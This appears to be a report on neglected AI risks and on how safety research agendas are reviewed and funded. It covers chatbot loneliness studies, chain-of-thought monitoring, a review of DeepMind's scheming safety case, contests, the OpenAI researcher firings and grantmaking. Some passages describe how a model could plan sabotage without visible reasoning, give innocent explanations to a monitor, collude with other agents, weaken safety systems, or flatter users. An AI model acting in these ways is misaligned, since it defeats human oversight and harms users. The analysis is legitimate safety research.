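Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a study of Americans aged 18 to 24 that has the same problem. Those who had used chatbots for mental health support were more likely to have significant depression or anxiety, but these conditions may have led them to seek support, just as people who see a therapist are more depressed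 than average because depression is a reason to go.

Following people over time helps to establish whether AI use or the harm came first, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) claims in its headline that chatbots will make readers lonelier, but the study it covers tracked more than 2,000 people for a year without assigning anyone to use AI. Long studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that companionship with AI predicted lower well-being about a year later, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which works only if their model accounts for why people left.

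#### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial can avoid these problems because it randomly assigns what each person does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers chose at random whether each person would type or speak to it and what kind of subject they would discuss.

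In a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the result most relevant to heavy use, but it is a correlation because participants chose how long to chat. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Some of the randomised comparisons are hard to interpret too, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent chatting. People with a voice chatbot talked for longer, so the adjustment removes part of any effect the voice may have had.

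A later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one. That would move a person from being lonelier than 50% of the group to being lonelier than about 46%. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People on the longer break also met more people in person, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

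This is decent evidence that ordinary use of AI slightly increases loneliness by replacing small exchanges between people. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. Those on the longer break could also earn $80 for complying, while the others could earn less than $6. The longer-break group was more likely to complete the final survey (86% vs. 74%). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for dropout, though no correction can fully replace the missing answers.

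The benefit was no greater for people who had used AI more each day, so the earlier correlation between heavy use and loneliness is harder to interpret as simple cause and effect.

Using AI for company may work differently. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. In another experiment, daily texting with a human peer helped more. These findings are compatible, since a conversation with AI could comfort someone in the moment and still replace a friendship that would have helped for longer.

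None of these trials tested for delusions or sameness. People on the longer break in Zhao and colleagues' trial felt more competent at the follow-up, but nobody tested whether their skills had improved.

### Could these harms become a catastrophe?

Harms to people who use AI may build on one another. *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who acts on a distorted belief can end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, which makes it harder to decide well the next time. The paper also cites the view that it would be an existential catastrophe if people became mere instruments for AI's judgements, even if everyone stayed alive.

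Skill loss could lead to disaster because most plans for controlling AI rely on people to notice its mistakes, and people may lose that ability through lack of practice. People who all consult one model are also less likely to disagree with it, which would weaken a second safeguard.

The opposing view is that these harms are serious but of a different kind. A delusion can destroy a person's life, but one user's delusion doesn't usually make another's worse, so the total harm grows roughly with the number of users. Courts, doctors and product regulators already know how to deal with such harms. Casper and Mindermann group mental health with consumer protection in their list of research priorities by policy area, and list loss of control separately. *Who's in Charge?* itself describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive than anything it measured.

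The second view seems right about delusions and self-harm, which deserve attention even without a link to human extinction. Adding that link could distract from practical remedies. The view is less convincing about skill loss, particularly among the people who supervise AI, although the evidence so far comes from short studies of doctors and students. All three harms differ from most consumer problems because a single update can affect hundreds of millions of people at once. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, though OpenAI was able to withdraw it within days.

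### What researchers still rarely study

Delusions and self-harm are no longer obscure risks. Moore and colleagues recount that in late 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of harms that included delusions and suicide, and 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus included mental health among its research priorities. Casper and Mindermann call for better ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, monitoring to identify vulnerable users, and real-world trials of effects on mental health, with cautious, staged releases like those for a new medicine. Their mental health priorities do not mention skill loss or sameness, which seem more neglected.

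Researchers have done little work on how AI affects professionals' skills over the long term, or on conversations in languages other than English, which Moore and colleagues had to leave out. The largest gap is the lack of a causal test for the rarest and worst outcomes. At a rate of 0.07%, fewer than one person in a 625-person trial would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania. To have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate, researchers would need about 112,000 people in each group.

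Only AI companies have that many users. They could run such a trial by giving a less sycophantic model to a randomly chosen group first and comparing that group with everyone else. Outside researchers would need access to the results and, with consent, to some record of users' health that doesn't depend on the company's detection system. Psychiatrists' notes are one possibility. Moore and colleagues cite a review of such notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

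## Paid criticism and outside review of research agendas

Most of the hypotheses discussed so far became known because a few researchers decided to write about them, which is an unreliable way to find gaps. A funder or company could instead pay people to look for faults and omissions in a *research agenda*, a set of linked research questions with a stated reason why answering them would reduce risk. This is usually called red-teaming, though that term more often means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

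Outside reviewers spent four person-months on a Google DeepMind safety argument and found important gaps in it. Prize contests have been less useful for finding neglected risks, mostly because their rules specified which questions entrants had to answer.

### How to red-team an agenda

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers behind the agenda write down what has to be true for their work to reduce risk.
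2. For each assumption, they describe the harm that could follow if it is false.
3. Outsiders list the ways they think AI could cause serious harm in the same setting, before they see the researchers' list.
4. Somebody compares the two lists.
5. The researchers answer every gap in writing. They can add work on it, show that somebody else covers it, or explain why it doesn't matter.

One example of a research agenda is monitoring what AI models write while they reason. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and other companies soon built their own. In 2025, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this view into how AI agents make decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The agenda depends on at least four assumptions.

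| Assumption | Possible harm if it is false |
|---|---|
| Models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult tasks | A model plans sabotage without writing anything down |
| The text reflects the reasoning behind the model's actions | The monitor approves a harmful action that comes with an innocent explanation |
| Companies keep building models that reason in readable text | Monitoring stops working once a more opaque design performs better |
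| A harmful plan is visible in one model's reasoning | A group of agents does damage although each one's reasoning looks harmless |

Suppose an accident investigator, an economist and a lawyer now make their own list. The investigator worries that staff will stop checking the monitor's alerts because most are false. The economist expects competition to favour opaque designs, a risk already in the table. The lawyer worries that an executive who controls the monitor could use the company's AI to seize power. The table is missing the investigator's and the lawyer's risks. The researchers might respond to the first by testing whether staff still notice real problems. They might legitimately say the second is outside their agenda, but the company could then no longer cite monitoring as a safeguard against its own leaders.

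Research can go well even while an assumption behind it fails. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused but shared the worry about a race toward models that nobody can monitor. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that companies agree not to pursue such designs. An agreement of this kind is the type of answer needed for the third row of the table, because better monitoring techniques would not help if models revealed no thinking to read.

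Independent lists also give a rough idea of how much both groups missed. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches:

estimated total = researchers' items × outsiders' items ÷ items on both lists

If the researchers list 12 threats and the outsiders list 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The two lists contain 16 different threats, so about 4 are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the groups think independently. People who have read the same papers will agree more often than independent groups would, which makes the estimate too low. Choosing some outsiders from other fields helps. If the outsiders see the researchers' list first, the overlap is meaningless.

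### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI system could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. The company's tests suggested that the model did not have both, so it should be unable to cause severe harm even if misaligned.

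*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft of the paper. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then did its own analysis of *risk pathways*, the routes by which a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and compared it with the developer's. The comparison was not blind because the reviewers had already read the safety case. They now recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before they see the developer's.

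Google DeepMind had considered AI that sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers described some similar pathways, including one in which a model weakens the company's safety systems and a more capable successor takes advantage. But they also added kinds of pathway that the safety case largely leaves out:

- Staff rely on AI for so much of their work that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control.
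- Human error creates unsafe conditions, or the AI is simply unreliable, and severe harm follows without any hidden aim.
- The software around a model, such as its memory and tools, makes up for abilities that the model lacks when tested alone.

Overreliance seems the most valuable addition, because even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to it. The reviewers consider overreliance highly plausible where oversight is weak. They rate the plausibility of deliberate weakening of safety systems as low to moderate, but rising.

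Barrett and colleagues also dispute the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind uses this premise to argue that an AI system would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers themselves set for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise as worded, and someone who made such a change on purpose might have needed little stealth.

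The reviewers found the test results moderately good evidence that the model did poorly on the stealth tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked stealth ability in real use.

The review has its own limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which offsets a developer's bias but can produce the opposite one. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. The project also ended after one round. Google DeepMind had no obligation to respond to each gap, and the reviewers report no change in its plans.

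A shorter review may provide much of the benefit. When the reviewers pooled their notes from the first reading, they already had many of the concerns they later developed in detail. A funder who can't fund four person-months of review could ask several people with different backgrounds to read an agenda separately for a day or two. Skill still matters, since reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more problems.

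### What three prize contests achieved

A contest can reach hundreds of critics whom funders would not have thought to hire. Three contests between 2022 and 2023 came from the effective altruism movement and funders close to it. The movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and it has paid for a lot of AI safety research.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Winners | Documented effect |
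|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | $120,000 | 341 | 31 | GiveWell accepted a criticism of one of its estimates |
| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | Not known | None, since the fund collapsed before the deadline | None |
| Open Philanthropy AI worldviews contest, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | 6 | None reported |

The clearest example of an effect on spending comes from the criticism contest. Three researchers argued that GiveWell, which recommends charities, had overestimated the value of treating children for parasitic worms because it didn't properly account for how the benefits fade. GiveWell agreed that the fading should lower its estimate, and said making the change earlier would have redirected $2–8 million in grants. Their entry won only $1,000. The largest award, $25,000, went to a pair of essays on GiveWell's models,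 although the judges weren't sure the findings should change any of its recommendations.

The judges also gave no prize to an entry that criticized the movement's reliance on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though one judge singled it out for praise. The entry argued that this reliance created conflicts of interest that the movement had failed to acknowledge. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The entry had not predicted this, but the dependence it criticized proved very damaging.

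The organisers had planned to spend $100,000, according to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, praised them for paying for public criticism but objected to assumptions in the announcement. The judges gave that essay $1,000 too, although many of them disagreed with it. One judge suspected that entries attacking the movement's foundations tended to offer fewer clear recommendations, which would make deep criticism harder to act on even when it is right.

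The Future Fund, funded with FTX money, tried to make its beliefs easier to challenge by stating them as probabilities. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead gave a 15% chance that AI escaping human control would cause an existential catastrophe if AI able to do any human job arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%, and more for larger changes. It would judge the entries itself, but a panel of people with strong forecasting records would look for entries it had unfairly rejected. After FTX failed, Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes.

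The prize design was flawed because it paid people to correct the probability of a familiar danger but not to find an unfamiliar one. The fund said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the AI problem, but a commenter pointed out that somebody who proved this couldn't win any of the prizes. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly easily, which is understandable.

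Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety that is now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar contest the next year. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winning entries with prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The entries discuss when powerful AI will arrive and how likely known dangers are. One estimates that, by default, the chance of AI pretending to be aligned is below 1%. None proposes a new threat model, which is unsurprising because the contest asked about timelines and the level of catastrophic risk.

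Schukraft does not report that any entry changed a grant. The judges liked some entries for stating an argument clearly even when they rejected its conclusion. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that had not entered the contest, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

Contests also pay most critics badly. Prize money averaged about $350 per entry in 2022 and $1,670 in 2023. That may be enough for an essay someone already wanted to write, but not for months of work like the DeepMind review. To find neglected risks, a funder could publish its list of threats, offer prizes for the most serious omissions, and promise to answer the winners publicly. It would also need to set aside money to act on their findings, which could mean funding research that most experts rank low.

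### Do hired critics change minds?

Psychologists have compared sincere dissenters with people told to disagree. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The experimenters had secretly written all the messages each participant received from the others. Every participant favoured a low sum. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

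Participants faced identical arguments from either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. Those who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the assigned position. Participants produced more and better solutions to a management problem when they heard a sincere dissenter than when they heard any of the devil's advocates. Asking people to disagree seems to have removed the benefit of dissent, even when they believed what they were arguing.

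Other researchers have found similar advantages for real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave each member of 135 three-person groups different information about four job candidates, so the groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. Groups that started out divided did better than groups that started out agreeing on the wrong candidate, which hardly ever succeeded.

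An assigned critic may still be better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than 20 years of research in which devil's advocacy improved group performance compared with expert-based methods that involved no conflict. This is consistent with Nemeth's main finding, since an assigned critic could be more useful than an unchallenged expert but less useful than a sincere opponent.

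Paying critics who already doubt the agenda is better than telling a loyal colleague to attack it. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* explains that a devil's advocate has little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument hard, and suggests giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead. The DeepMind review team fits that advice fairly well because it included specialists in both system safety and machine learning.

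Nemeth's result is also a reason for caution about paid reviewers, because they too disagree at somebody's request. But the comparison is loose, because her participants reacted to a short discussion, whereas researchers can study a written review for weeks and check its claims. Requiring researchers to answer each point should also make it harder for them to dismiss a critic as playing a part, though none of these experiments tested this.

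### What criticism can cost an insider

A critic who enters a contest and doesn't win has only wasted some time. Employees often know more than outside critics about what their company's safety plans leave out, but they can lose their jobs for pointing this out.

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

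OpenAI's research leaders say the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach beyond what the researchers have described but doesn't specify it. They deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR. OpenAI's security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

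The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni says OpenAI had permitted the conversations with Greenblatt. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, recalls being told that the problem was how Korbak had done this, but being given no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak attributes the firing to months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

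Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence that would settle it is private. Either way, the dismissals could discourage criticism, because other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong and can't be sure how to avoid it. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Korbak is not a neutral witness, but that fear would be a reasonable response to such a vague explanation.

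In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and regards clear rules as an early test of whether it did. Anthropic already has a rule of this kind, under which its staff should share information with METR's researchers, except in certain categories such as model design.

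OpenAI has since let in more outside assessors, but with less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September he committed to giving outside assessors the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, who could have helped the assessors find their blind spots (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

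The terms for Apollo Research, as Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

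Outside reviewers are also limited by time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo's six-person team will have four months.

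Apollo's task is to check four claims about whether OpenAI's models might work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Its researchers could disprove one of these claims without ever asking which other dangers OpenAI has overlooked. Transluce has the more open task of looking for gaps in some of OpenAI's own alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI could easily widen the search by asking all four organisations for their own lists of threats before telling them which claims to check.

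## Funding that does not depend on agreement among experts

After critics find a gap in a research agenda, someone has to fund work on it. *Heterodox funding* means grants for work that most of a field's experts would not rank highly. Several AI safety funders make such grants, mostly by letting individuals award money without a committee's approval. Some of the money has gone to people who proposed the risk hypotheses discussed above. Studies of science funding give good reasons to distrust the fine distinctions committees make when ranking proposals, but little evidence that a single enthusiastic grantmaker judges them better.

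### Why averaging favours safe proposals

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, and a funder pays for anything that averages at least 6.5.

| Proposal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an existing test for deception | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 |
| Study extortion between AI systems | 10, 10, 4, 3, 3 | 6.0 |

Suppose a funder averages five reviewers' scores and chooses a deception test over an extortion study that two reviewers loved and three disliked. The extortion study loses partly because the scale stops at 10. If reviewers could state how much good each project would do, all five might put the deception test at about 7, while the two enthusiasts put the extortion study at 50 and the other three put it at 0. The extortion study would then average 20, nearly three times as high as the deception test. But if the enthusiasts are wrong, the cap helps keep their scores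 from winning money for a poor project.

Reviewers may also mark proposals down for being novel. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly matched reviewers with medical research proposals, creating 2,130 pairs, and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites another experiment, in which 605 experienced reviewers disagreed more about riskier work. However, disagreement among reviewers is not a reliable sign of a new idea. Across 49 journals, reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty.

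### Who pays for AI safety

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main funders give. The last column divides 2025 giving by the number of grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Not given | – |
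| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 0 | – |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not given | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. If the numbers are taken at face value, Coefficient Giving's share of all giving in the bulletin falls from almost three quarters in 2025 to just over half in 2026. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

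Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have the averaging problem. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If a new idea fails there, it is more likely because none of the roughly 70 AI safety staff believes in it, or because none has heard of it, than because they disagree about it. The bulletin says Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. Staff time is its main constraint, which gives it a reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones.

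Governments and companies also decide which safety research gets funded. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and announced 60 grantees, so fewer than 8% succeeded. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on safety research by their own staff.

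Having several funders helps an organisation that they all like. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of one research group, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by an industry association. But a researcher with an unpopular threat model needs one funder who will support work that the others would not.

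Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, may be a funder that does not depend on agreement among experts. Its three AI safety priorities are misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the last two get little attention elsewhere. Longview has a separate fund for digital minds. If Macroscopic gives $100 million as planned, its choice of priorities will probably help work on AI welfare and cooperation more than a new voting rule at another funder could.

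### Letting each recommender spend separately

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each of its recommenders states how the value of giving a project more money falls as the project receives more (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving the next slice of money to whichever project they value most at that point, without a vote.

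In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe can each direct $100,000, in $50,000 increments. They agree about a steady project, but only Ana sees any value in a divisive one.

| Slice | Value of the steady project, all three | Value of the divisive project, Ana | Value of the divisive project, Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 1 | 0 |
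| Fifth | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ana goes first and chooses the divisive project, because she values its first slice at 10 and the steady project's first slice at 9. Ben and Chloe then give the steady project its first two slices. On her second turn, Ana chooses the divisive project again, because its second slice is worth 8 to her and the steady project's third is worth 7. Ben and Chloe choose the steady project again, so it ends with $200,000 and the divisive project with $100,000.

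If the fund averaged the three opinions instead, the first slice of the divisive project would be worth 3.3. Even the sixth slice of the steady project is worth 4, so the steady project would get all $300,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses both individual recommenders' judgments and an average of them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders and a simulated thirteenth that used the average of their values. The simulated recommender directed $3.6 million, about 10% of the $34.3 million total. The three people on one specialised panel, the Freedom Track, directed $14 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million.

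That panel supplied $689,000 of the $706,000 recommended for the Alignment in Complex Systems group, where Kulveit works on gradual disempowerment. The simulated average gave the group nothing, perhaps because the panel had already covered its needs, so this may not be a case of a minority backing an idea that the average would have missed. A year earlier, the simulated average had supplied $52,000 of the group's $64,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Part of the 2025 money also depended on other donors, because the group had to raise $204,000 elsewhere to claim the full $306,000 that Tallinn had pledged as matching funds.

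The same round included recommended grants of $258,000 for John Wentworth, $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk and $103,000 for Forethought, where Davidson studies coups. These were general grants, so the recipients could spend them on other subjects. One of the recommenders was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had argued that catastrophic risk can accumulate. The process can therefore fund people with unusual views and let such people help decide who else gets funded.

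Recommenders have little time for each proposal. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is nine minutes per application, with no time for discussion. Mowshowitz spends longer, sometimes several times longer, and says the process was clearly breaking down. The rush probably hurts proposals about unfamiliar threat models most, because they take longer to understand than proposals for another year of work on a known problem.

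*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) introduces a platform that opens this process to many donors. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests, and nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Donors who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, suppose a donor with $3 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller donor pays the other $25,000 plus the remaining $50,000.

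The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The platform's evaluators include Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who were both recommenders for Tallinn's fund in 2025, so it has so far broadened the pool of donors more than the pool of evaluators.

### Small grants from individuals

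*Regranting* means giving a knowledgeable person a budget and letting them choose the grants. In 2025, 13 regrantors at Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, gave away $2 million in total.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts that in October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave Robert Long $7,200, enough for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. This is the best-documented grant for a hypothesis in this report, and one of the smallest. Long had been unsure whether to ask AI companies even for a desk and access to their models. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which assessed Claude Opus 4 and has raised more than $2 million. Long says the grant was "absolutely clutch", though the money might have been available elsewhere.

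Manifund considers another early grant its greatest success. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. By Manifund's calculation, the original stake grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total cost of Manifund's regranting.

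This calculation treats later money from a large funder as proof of value. It is decent evidence that regrantors can spot promising researchers early. But it can't show that they support valuable work the large funders never come to like, since such work would score zero. Manifund also chose its examples after seeing how they turned out. A fairer test would follow every grant and the applicants the regrantors nearly funded.

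### One reviewer's approval

Some science funders let one reviewer overrule the rest of a panel, a power usually called a *golden ticket*. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, which individuals make from their own budgets before the main round. In 2025 Wentworth received $200,000 this way, and Kulveit's group received $30,000.

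A golden ticket makes sense if the lone supporter knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. For each year, Wang used several rules to fill hypothetical extra places, equal to 10% of the papers the conference had accepted. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another chose papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, based on the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers. Wang then compared how often other researchers later cited the papers chosen by each rule.

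The papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone enthusiast (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The lone-enthusiast rule did about as well as a lottery. Choosing the papers with the most disagreement worked better than the lone-enthusiast rule, but was not clearly better than a lottery. The extortion proposal in the earlier example would do badly under the lone-enthusiast rule because its two highest scores are equal.

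This is the most direct test so far, and it counts against golden tickets. But none of the reviewers held one. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a paper they would stake their reputation on, and a high score doesn't show that they would. Wang also measured citations in percentiles, so a paper that founded a new field would count for barely more than one that was merely popular. People who defend golden tickets mostly hope for rare, very large successes, and percentiles don't show how large those successes are.

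Discretion may work better when the person using it has studied the whole proposal. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers. Wang reports that an earlier study found no significant harm to the projects' short-term performance.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't tell good proposals from slightly better ones, a funder might as well choose among the good ones by lottery. The evidence on how well review scores predict results is mixed. A 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. In another study, of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants, reviewers' rankings would have placed a grant that led to a highly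 cited paper above one that didn't 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Both studies followed only funded projects, so neither can show how well reviewers identify proposals that don't deserve funding. The rankings could be useful for rejecting bad proposals even if they order good ones poorly.

Chance affects which applications fall just above or below the funding cutoff. Australian researchers used the spread of reviewers' scores to simulate how 2,705 grant applications would have fared with different reviewers. Of the 620 that had won grants, 59% lost in some of the simulations. Only 9% of all the applications won in every simulation.

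In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder chooses at random from the rest. The British Academy has used one for small research grants since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 grants from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed the check in that round too, each applicant who passed had roughly a one in three chance of a grant.

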